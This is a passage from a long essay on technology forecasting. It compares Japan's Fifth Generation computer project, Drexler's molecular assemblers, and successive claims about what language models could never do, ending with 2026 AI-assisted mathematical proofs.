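Stevens thinks the West was afraid of losing its lead in basic research, and of being unable to respond quickly if Japan turned the results into products. Those fears were reasons to act even if Japan had only a small chance of success. But once several governments were funding similar work, an observer could easily take their spending as independent confirmation that the plan was sound. Gaines noted at the time that the Japanese plan's credibility was being used to justify related research in the West.

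The plan's detail was part of its appeal. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) considered the plan the most valuable part of the project and called it a "Road Map" for computer research that was still relevant ten years later. He also remarked that replacing "Logic" with "Neural Networks" throughout would make it almost identical to the plan for MITI's next project. He meant this as praise, but if the same plan works equally well for two very different methods, its detail is little evidence that either will succeed.

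### The case for the project

Bibel called the project "an outstanding success", judging it by how the world differed from one in which Japan had never tried. In his view, it had shown that logic could be used for both hardware and software, and had brought hundreds of young Japanese researchers up to date. He declined to judge it by its original targets, public expectations or its economic impact, which he put at close to zero. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* also credits the project with many results in parallel computing and with training a generation of researchers.

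Most of the reviewers had a stake in the verdict. Shapiro (1992) came from the same field, and his programming language had influenced ICOT's. His *Report* nonetheless compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and asked for ICOT to continue. Shapiro agreed with much of what they said. He thought ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that its approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

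Stevens pointed out that a negative result in basic research is not a failure, and that only Japan had been willing to pay for the answers. This is a good defence of the spending but not of the forecast, because the experiment's outcome was too uncertain to justify promising a translation system by a certain date.

Treleaven also defended the planners by arguing that they had no alternative to logic in 1982, when he thought neural networks were a good seven years away. Neural networks, which learn from examples, later provided several of the promised abilities. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and neural networks now transcribe speech and translate for millions of people. Bar-Hillel was right that translation depends on background knowledge, but wrong to conclude that machines would never approach a qualified human translator. Like the rocket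 critics, he had not allowed for a different design, which could pick up much of that knowledge from text without anyone writing rules.

Logic programming, which MITI had expected to produce AI, went out of fashion after 1992, though its ideas survived in languages such as Erlang. *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) presents a new language descended from the ones ICOT used. Most programmers found such languages too difficult, so Shapiro has an AI model, Claude, write the programs.

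### The five questions in 1982

No known physical law ruled out a computer that could converse and translate. Human brains showed that a physical system could do both, but not that it could do so by logical inference. Fuchi acknowledged this in an interview that Gaines quotes, saying that formal logic was the only solution available and that more research on human thinking was needed.

Engineers could name the steps to a fast inference machine, so they had a real roadmap for that part of the project. They had none for a machine that understood ordinary language, because nobody knew how to give a computer enough everyday knowledge. The chip industry's planners would have marked that step in red on their own roadmaps, to show that it had no known solution. A target of 10,000 rules made the problem look like a matter of quantity.

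Inferences per second was a good measure of the hardware but hardly measured understanding. AI benchmarks have a similar problem when models' scores rise faster than their usefulness at work. The plan included better measures, such as the accuracy and cost of translation, but by 1992 the project's defenders were citing the machines' speed. Meeting a milestone on time makes a forecast more credible only if the milestone measures something that the goal depends on and that still limits progress toward it.

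MITI funded the work throughout, which had a drawback. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, counts Japan's ability to stick to a plan among the causes of the failure. The plan had seemed wise in 1982, but the computer industry had since moved in a different direction.

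## Molecular assemblers, 1981 to 2026: a detailed design without a path

The American engineer Eric Drexler spent years designing a machine in detail but declined to say when anyone would build it, unlike the Fifth Generation's planners, who set dates for a machine they did not know how to build.

A molecular assembler would make objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that each one bonds at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react where they happen to collide. Chemists choose the ingredients and the temperature, but they have no general way to make a molecule attach to one site and not to an identical site beside it.

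In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed that people learn to design proteins and then use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined assemblers that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, instead describes a kind of factory, in which conveyors carry molecules to tiny computer-controlled arms and larger arms join the resulting parts until the product is big enough to pick up. Drexler expected such a factory to be fast, because a moving part a million times smaller can complete its motion a million times as often. In a 2011 lecture summarised in the Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* (2011), he spoke of materials 100 times stronger than steel.

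### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, resembles the first phase of ordinary design, when engineers check that a product could work. It uses only well-tested physics. His example in *Engines of Creation* is Leonardo da Vinci. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage, so his designs for gears, chain drives and ball bearings were sound, though centuries passed before anyone could make the parts accurately enough. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody yet had a science of aerodynamics. Drexler argues that people now know more about atoms and bonds than Leonardo's contemporaries knew about steel.

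The designer also leaves wide margins. An engineer planning a suspension bridge does not need to know the exact stress in a cable, only that it is well below the breaking stress. A design with a large margin still works after small corrections to the theory behind it, whereas one good measurement can overturn a scientific theory because the theory makes exact claims.

Finally, the designer gives no dates. Drexler notes that the space shuttle was clearly possible, but forecasts of its cost were wrong by billions of dollars and forecasts of its first launch by several years. Physicists in the mid-1950s could see that semiconductors allowed microscopic circuits, but they could not foresee the many manufacturing tricks that would make them practical. Sometimes people find a shortcut. Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny machines could direct chemical synthesis, and biochemists later learned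 to make DNA to order without such machines.

Drexler objects when scientists call such work "speculative". He says the word suits guesses about undiscovered science, but not designs that rest on known science. His point is fair about the physics, but an assembler is still a speculative technology for a forecaster's purposes, because some of the steps needed to build one are missing.

### Can the arm hold still?

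Heat is an obvious problem because atoms jiggle at room temperature, and an arm only about a hundred atoms thick might shake too much to place a molecule accurately. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on this, but the core of the calculation is short.

Treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness, kₛ, is the sideways force needed to bend its tip by a given distance, and bending the tip by a distance x takes an energy of ½kₛx². Heat supplies an average of ½kT in each direction, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the typical size of the wobble, σ:

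σ² = kT/kₛ

At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, and the bond between two carbon atoms is more than seven times as long. The chance that the tip strays sideways by more than a distance r at any moment is

exp(−kₛr²/2kT)

Suppose a molecule bonds in the wrong place if the tip strays by 0.15 nanometres, roughly the length of that bond.

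| Stiffness | Typical wobble | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 1 in 800,000 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 600 billion |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 4 × 10²³ |

Doubling the stiffness of a part squares the chance of an error, which makes errors much rarer. Merkle (1991) pointed out in *Reliability of nanocomputers* that stiffness grows in proportion to size in the parts of Drexler's mechanical computer, so a designer who needs fewer errors can make the parts twice as big. Drexler's arm is 100 nanometres tall and 30 nanometres wide and contains about four million atoms. He calculated that it would make one error in 10¹⁵ operations, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle.

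However, designers cannot enlarge the reactive molecule at the end of the arm. Drexler estimated that one slender molecular tool would have a sideways stiffness of only about 6 newtons per metre. He proposed bracing its base, which raised the estimate to 65.

So heat would not necessarily prevent the arm from positioning molecules accurately. The calculation does not settle whether the molecules will react as intended once in position, or how anyone would build the first arm.

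### What ribosomes prove

Every living cell contains machines that build molecules from instructions. A ribosome links amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, and the finished chain folds into a protein. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can make complicated products in huge quantities.

But ribosomes are soft and work in water, which helps to fold the chain of amino acids into shape. They use a small set of these acids and cannot make diamond or steel. Drexler's machines are stiff and dry, and cells contain nothing like them. He compares cells to the birds that showed Leonardo that flight was possible, but birds were no evidence that Leonardo's own flying machines would fly.

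### Fat fingers, sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so Smalley thought an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be sticky, so an atom might bond to its finger and not come off.

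Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) contains the whole exchange. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes have none either. His arm would hold a molecule and bring its reactive end to the right place, and the other atoms would stay put because they were already bonded to their neighbours.

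This answered the original objection, which, like Bickerton's argument about rockets, had ruled out one design but not the goal. Smalley then turned to the mention of enzymes. He argued that an assembler that used them would need water, and so could never make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If it didn't use them, Drexler was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

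Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Holding two molecules in alignment has some of the effect of a catalyst, and keeping all other molecules away prevents most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent. If a combination still gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose another product. Manufacturers already make diamond and semiconductors from vapour, without any liquid.

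Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that an arm that pushed two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably. He closed by accusing Drexler of frightening children. He had just read thirty school essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half of the students assumed that self-replicating robots were possible.

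Smalley never showed that controlled chemistry needs a liquid. The next year, in a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse that claim. Smalley's objection about the short list of reactions was better, but only experiments could test it, and Drexler had none to offer. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems* and said little about building the first tools except that it would take several stages and a coordinated effort.

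They were also arguing about different machines. Smalley was mainly attacking the self-replicating robots Drexler had described in 1986, while Drexler was defending his 1992 factory design. Smalley worried that nanotechnology research would lose public support because of frightening stories, and Drexler worried that false reassurance would leave the United States unprepared.

### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

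The US Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without an arm to place them. The National Research Council committee that carried out the study also considered Drexler's proposal in its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It found that his arguments used accepted science, and compared them to Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. But showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it, and the committee thought the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy".

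The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such machines, or the range of reactions they could perform, but it did not call them impossible. It recommended funding experiments to test the key ideas. This seems the right verdict on the evidence of the time, though it gave little support to either Drexler's critics or his supporters.

The review also extrapolates that if the smallest feature chip factories could print kept halving in size every five years, it would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. The committee warned that transistors would stop working before then, which might remove the reason to keep shrinking them.

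A year later, Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) offered a plan. It cited the semiconductor industry's roadmap as a model and divided the work into three "horizons". Drexler helped lead the project, which held workshops at three national laboratories.

| Horizon | Ways of building | Examples of what people could build |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ribosomes, self-assembly, microscope tips that alter surfaces | DNA frameworks with 1,000 separate attachment points |
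| II | Artificial molecular machines that build things in liquids | Systems of 1,000 components, 100 nanometres across |
| III | Molecular assembly lines that work without a liquid | Laptops as fast as 2020s supercomputers, factories that make further factories |

Most of the methods in Horizon I already existed in 2007. The table doesn't give dates or show how far each method had to improve. On the chip industry's colour code, much of Horizon III would have been red. The roadmap did predict that continuing Moore's law would require atomic precision, probably within 15 years, but transistor counts kept rising past 2022 without it.

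### Hanson's question about distance

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputes Drexler's timing. He calls Drexler "absolutely right" that physical law allows this kind of manufacturing, but points out that we can infer little from physical law about how soon people will achieve it. Drexler's conclusions are consistent with a few more centuries of growth at today's rate, or with millennia of slower growth.

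Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, researchers had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, that leaves about 60 to 240 years, which he rounded to one to three centuries. The percentages are only a guess, since nobody has defined a unit for the distance, and Hanson asked experts for better estimates.

Hanson also thought that Drexler had broken his own rule. Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance* suggests that advanced nanotechnology could arrive suddenly and perhaps soon, but Hanson found no argument for this except that the finished machines would work fast. Jet aircraft cross the world quickly, but they took a long time to invent. One reader replied that it would be reasonable to expect an acceleration if intelligent machines did much of the research.

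Others were less careful than Drexler about dates. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s.

### The first experiments with carbon and silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. Researchers have used these tips to move single atoms for more than three decades. But they seldom know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes it hard to control a chemical reaction there.

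CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reversed the roles of tip and surface in a scanning tunneling microscope. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how its researchers stood tall molecules on a flat silicon surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure, and the chip is the surface being built on. The researchers used this method to pull hydrogen atoms off the chip. Damian Allis, one of the company's chemists, writes in a Somewhereville post, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), that the company had for years filed patents instead of publishing papers.

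In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding pairs of carbon atoms to a silicon chip. They worked at four degrees above absolute zero. Each of their molecular tools stood on three legs and carried two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. They first cleared two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, and removed the iodine with a voltage. Then they switched the voltage off and moved the chip towards the tool in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, leaving the carbon pair on the chip.

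This succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The researchers placed nine pairs in an X, and joined new pairs to old ones to make four-carbon chains. The hardest step, completing a second chain beside the first, worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

These reactions take place in a vacuum, without enzymes, so Smalley was wrong that controlled chemistry needs a liquid. His warning about unwanted reactions was much more accurate. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same tool deposited its carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom off the chip.

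The researchers then changed the conditions, as Drexler had said an engineer would. To make a tool that only removed silicon, they replaced one of its germanium atoms with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. Preparing the site with hydrogen had similarly made the carbon reaction reliable. The list of dependable reactions is still short, but it now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon pairs.

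Future Timeline (2026) reported that Allis had worked on the theory for 22 years before these results. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both 2026 papers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the work, cautions that the experiments do not amount to an assembler.

These results are still far from what Drexler's design requires. At a success rate of 93 percent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without a mistake about once in a thousand tries, and Drexler's arm has four million atoms. A hundred perfect removals are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent, while his design assumes one in 10¹⁵. Researchers can inspect their work after each step and repair some mistakes, but a factory performing a million steps a second could not stop to do that. The cold also helps, since thermal wobble at 4 kelvin is about a ninth of what it is at room temperature. These experiments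 therefore do not test Drexler's calculation under the conditions he had in mind.

On the roadmap's scale, researchers have reached most of the methods in Horizon I and only fragments of the later horizons. Protein design, where Drexler's 1981 path began, has advanced furthest. AI now does much of the designing, and the field received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DNA construction is improving too. Brevix's newsletter *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) lists new rules for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures. For Horizon II, it mentions a molecular motor that directs the synthesis of another molecule, but this is far from a general-purpose machine that builds things in a liquid. CBN's chemistry resembles Horizon III because it needs no liquid, but it relies on a full-sized microscope for positioning. Nobody has yet used such chemistry to build a working part for a smaller machine.

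### The five questions in 2026

The known laws of physics appear to permit a molecular assembler. Neither the 2006 committee nor Hanson found an error in the physics, and Smalley's arguments did not identify one. How well an assembler would perform is less certain. Nature contains machines that build molecules to order, but none is rigid and dry, as the proposed assembler would be.

In the last chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler did name steps, working backwards from the finished factory, through simpler machines and then machines that work in liquids, to proteins and microscope tips. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning that the goal "cannot be achieved in a few steps or a few years". There is still no known method for several of the steps Drexler named.

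For most of the period, forecasters had nothing useful to measure. They can now track success rates, the length of an error-free sequence, the working temperature and the number of reliable reactions. A few more years of these figures would support a better, though still rough, estimate than Hanson could make.

Funding was scarce for most of this period. The 2007 roadmap relied on grants from a family foundation and a computer company, and it acknowledged that industry could seldom afford such long-term research. CBN is the main exception. Its June 2026 paper was signed by 58 people.

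The forty years without an assembler are therefore only weak evidence against the design, because hardly anyone tried to build one. They are stronger evidence against the belief that an assembler was close, since an easy path would probably have attracted funding. Lack of money explains only part of the delay. Earlier funding might have brought the experiments of 2026 forward, but a funder who read *Nanosystems* in 1992 would have found a detailed account of the finished factory and much less about which experiment to pay for first. Drexler's calculation of the arm's wobble would be equally correct whenever the first assembler arrived, or if none ever did.

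## What language models were said to be unable to do

Unlike molecular assemblers, language models have thousands of researchers testing them and companies spending heavily to improve them, so people soon notice when a model fails at something. Critics have often concluded from such failures that no later model would succeed, and a few have offered a proof.

A language model reads text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

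### Sorting failures by cause

Models sometimes fail a test because the test is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of coding ability. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that 59.4 percent of these problems had serious flaws, and that some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models had memorised some of the answers, so the test could overstate their ability as well as understate it.

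If the failure is real, what it says about later models depends on its cause.

| Cause | What would remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scale or data | A larger model or more text | Judging whether a bet was wise |
| Poor prompting or tools | Asking differently, or letting the model write a program | Long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle |
| Training method | Training the same kind of network differently | Reasoning through many steps |
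| Architecture | A different network, or a different way of running it | "Exclusive or" in a single-layer network |
| A limit on any computer | Nothing | Predicting whether any given program will ever stop |

One can seldom tell from the failure alone what caused it. A model that multiplies two long numbers incorrectly may need more training or only a calculator.

The last row is an impossibility result, a proof that something cannot be done under stated assumptions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit will apply to every future model, but it is a poor argument against AGI because people have no general method for the task either.

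### Single-layer networks, 1969

The perceptron, a learning machine from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot do certain simple things. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which requires the machine to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it has to satisfy four conditions:

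- Both inputs 0, stay off: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first input 1, switch on: w₁ > θ
- Only the second input 1, switch on: w₂ > θ
- Both inputs 1, stay off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No suitable weights exist, so more training cannot help.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off. But nobody had a good way to train several layers, and Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to multilayer networks to be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and asked other researchers to confirm or reject it. Interest in neural networks fell for more than a decade, partly because of the book. In 1986 David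 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which makes it possible to train several layers by working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The theorem still holds for single-layer networks, but it never covered deeper ones.

### A phone on a moving table, 2022

Yann LeCun gave his best-known example of something language models could not learn in a podcast interview in January 2022. If someone puts a phone on a table and pushes the table, the phone moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even a future "GPT-5000".

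Chatbots were answering the question correctly about a year later. Aschenbrenner uses the example against LeCun in his essay on AI forecasts, noting that GPT-4 reasoned about such situations with ease. The exact question was a poor test by then, because transcripts of the interview contained the answer, but models could also handle versions with other objects. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but a model could still work it out from the many descriptions of things that people carry, push and spill.

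LeCun still expects language models to fall short, and not only because he thinks they cannot plan. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that predicting every detail of noisy data, such as each pixel of a video, is hopeless, and that a machine should predict a simplified description instead. He also says that experts can supply model answers to common questions but never to the endless unusual ones. Brown University (2026) reports that he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. He now runs a company developing an alternative.

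LeCun makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* as saying that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday matters that need common sense or planning. This is harder to check than the claim about the phone because it doesn't include a specific task to test. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he expects them to do so by a different method.

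### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won, including one in which the model is given a bet and its result and has to answer whether the person was right to take it. Accepting a 90 percent chance of losing $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $5 is a bad decision even if the player wins. Larger models based their answer on the result more often than smaller ones did.

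The prompt helps to explain this, because it began with worked examples in which every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Small models answered more or less at random. Larger ones picked up the pattern that winning bets were good and losing bets were bad, but failed to identify it as the wrong one.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Performance kept falling on only four of them, while on six it fell and then rose. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got every question about the bets right, whereas a forecaster extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted that it would do worse than they did.

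### Apple's puzzles, 2025

Apple researchers made a broader claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

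The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. They also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. Giving them the method made no real difference on either the Tower of Hanoi or a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. The researchers inferred that the models had a fundamental difficulty carrying out logical steps.

Critics found that some of the river-crossing puzzles used in the tests had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models given only solvable versions could handle more than a hundred pairs of travellers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to asking for every move of a long solution. Several models wrote a working program when asked for one that would print the 32,767 moves of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. These trials were preliminary,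 and they changed the task. Writing a short program for a famous puzzle mostly requires knowing the method, while listing the moves requires following it thousands of times without error.

The sudden collapse could happen even if a model got each move right 99.9 percent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
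| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate can cause a steep fall in accuracy. That error rate does not explain why the models wrote less, or why they did badly on some short puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also found that models still had trouble at about eight disks when they could work in short stages, so the length of the answer was only part of the problem.

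In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used an ordinary language model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They told the model the strategy, had it make one move at a time with no memory of the rest, and let several copies vote on each move. If each copy errs once in a thousand moves, independently of the others, the majority of five copies is wrong about once in a hundred million moves, which leaves about a 1 percent chance of any mistake in a million. Most of the failure therefore came from how people had been using the models. Apple's result remains a fair warning about a single model working through a long task unchecked.

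### A proved limit on answering in one pass

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, all positions gather information from one another at the same time. This makes transformers fast to train, but it also means a long input gets no more stages of processing than a short one.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then gives a long list of swaps, such as "second and fifth". The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through each swap in turn. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this if there are many more swaps than layers, so it needs a shortcut that handles all the swaps in a few parallel stages.

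Theorists call the class of problems with such shortcuts TC⁰. A circuit of manageable size can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, using gates that each compute "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the model stores each number with modest precision, and they replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of stages in the whole circuit.

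Most theorists believe that the five-cups problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. It is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The TC⁰ limit itself is proved, but the claim that the listed tasks exceed it rests on a conjecture.

The limit no longer applies if the model can write down intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. The model writes where the ball is after the first swap, then reads that note and applies the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps. The table also uses a later result from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) for its second row.

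| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed set of states can, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can |

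These results assume a slightly idealised transformer. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the number of steps in the fourth row may be impractical for a large model.

In 2023 it was natural to forecast that transformers would remain bad at long reasoning. A theorem about models that answer at once supported the forecast, and in experiments GPT-4 did worse as problems required longer chains of dependent steps. The forecast failed within about a year because developers began training models to write long chains of thought before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to models used this way.

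People still make a more abstract version of the argument. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) compares language models to pocket calculators. Thomas points out that a given network can represent only a fixed set of ways to predict the next token, and that neither training nor extra computing at answer time enlarges that set. This is correct, but it understates what repetition can do. A calculator that can only add can still multiply if someone keeps feeding its answers back in. The same reply applies to *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025), which calls neural networks static and concludes that they cannot lead to AGI at any scale.

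### How much one failure should change a forecast

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to weigh such evidence. Suppose the forecaster is choosing between two explanations of a failure. Either larger models of the same kind will succeed, or the problem is structural and scale will never fix it. The numbers in this example are invented.

The forecaster starts by thinking the two equally likely. The task is hard, so a present model would have an 80 percent chance of failing even if scale will eventually fix the problem, and a 95 percent chance if the problem is structural. After one failure, the probability that it is structural is

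(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The failure hardly matters because both explanations predicted it.

Now suppose that three more generations appear, each trained with far more computing power, and none does any better. If scale could fix the problem, each generation might have a 30 percent chance of showing no progress. If the problem is structural, the chance might be 90 percent. Each flat result therefore triples the odds, and the combined odds are

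(0.95 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.30)³ ≈ 32 to 1

The table adds a forecaster who has seen many claimed limits fall and so starts at 20 percent.

| Evidence | Structural, starting from 50% | Structural, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 54% | 23% |
| One failure and one flat generation | 78% | 47% |
| One failure and three flat generations | 97% | 89% |
| One failure, then a clear improvement | 15% | 4% |

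The result depends heavily on the 30 percent. Models got worse at some tasks before they got better, which suggests that scores can stay flat for a while even when scale will help. If the chance of a flat result in that case is 60 percent per generation, three flat generations take the first forecaster only to 80 percent. The calculation also treats each generation as separate evidence. If all three lacked the same kind of training data, the second and third flat results add little.

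Even a firm conclusion that a problem is structural applies only to the method being scaled up. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a test of competition mathematics on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to reach 40 percent. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50 percent with 540 billion. Google had trained it on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that scale alone would not be enough and had said that new methods would probably be necessary, and those methods arrived in about a year.

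### Forecasts and results in mathematics

That summer, 169 people began forecasting the progress of AI and other technologies in a tournament. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

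The superforecasters and experts were much less accurate about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' typical guess for the year was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

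In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but not the sixth. They worked within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

A bias towards caution is one possible explanation, but the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, including the cost of hydrogen fuel. Superforecasters tend to rely on how often similar things have happened before, and in 2022 there was little to suggest that an AI would soon write Olympiad proofs. Anyone who assumed that the models would stay bad at mathematics would have made the same mistake.

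The results of 2026 went far beyond school contests. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day.

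*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude and guided the search, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They did not produce an explanation that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

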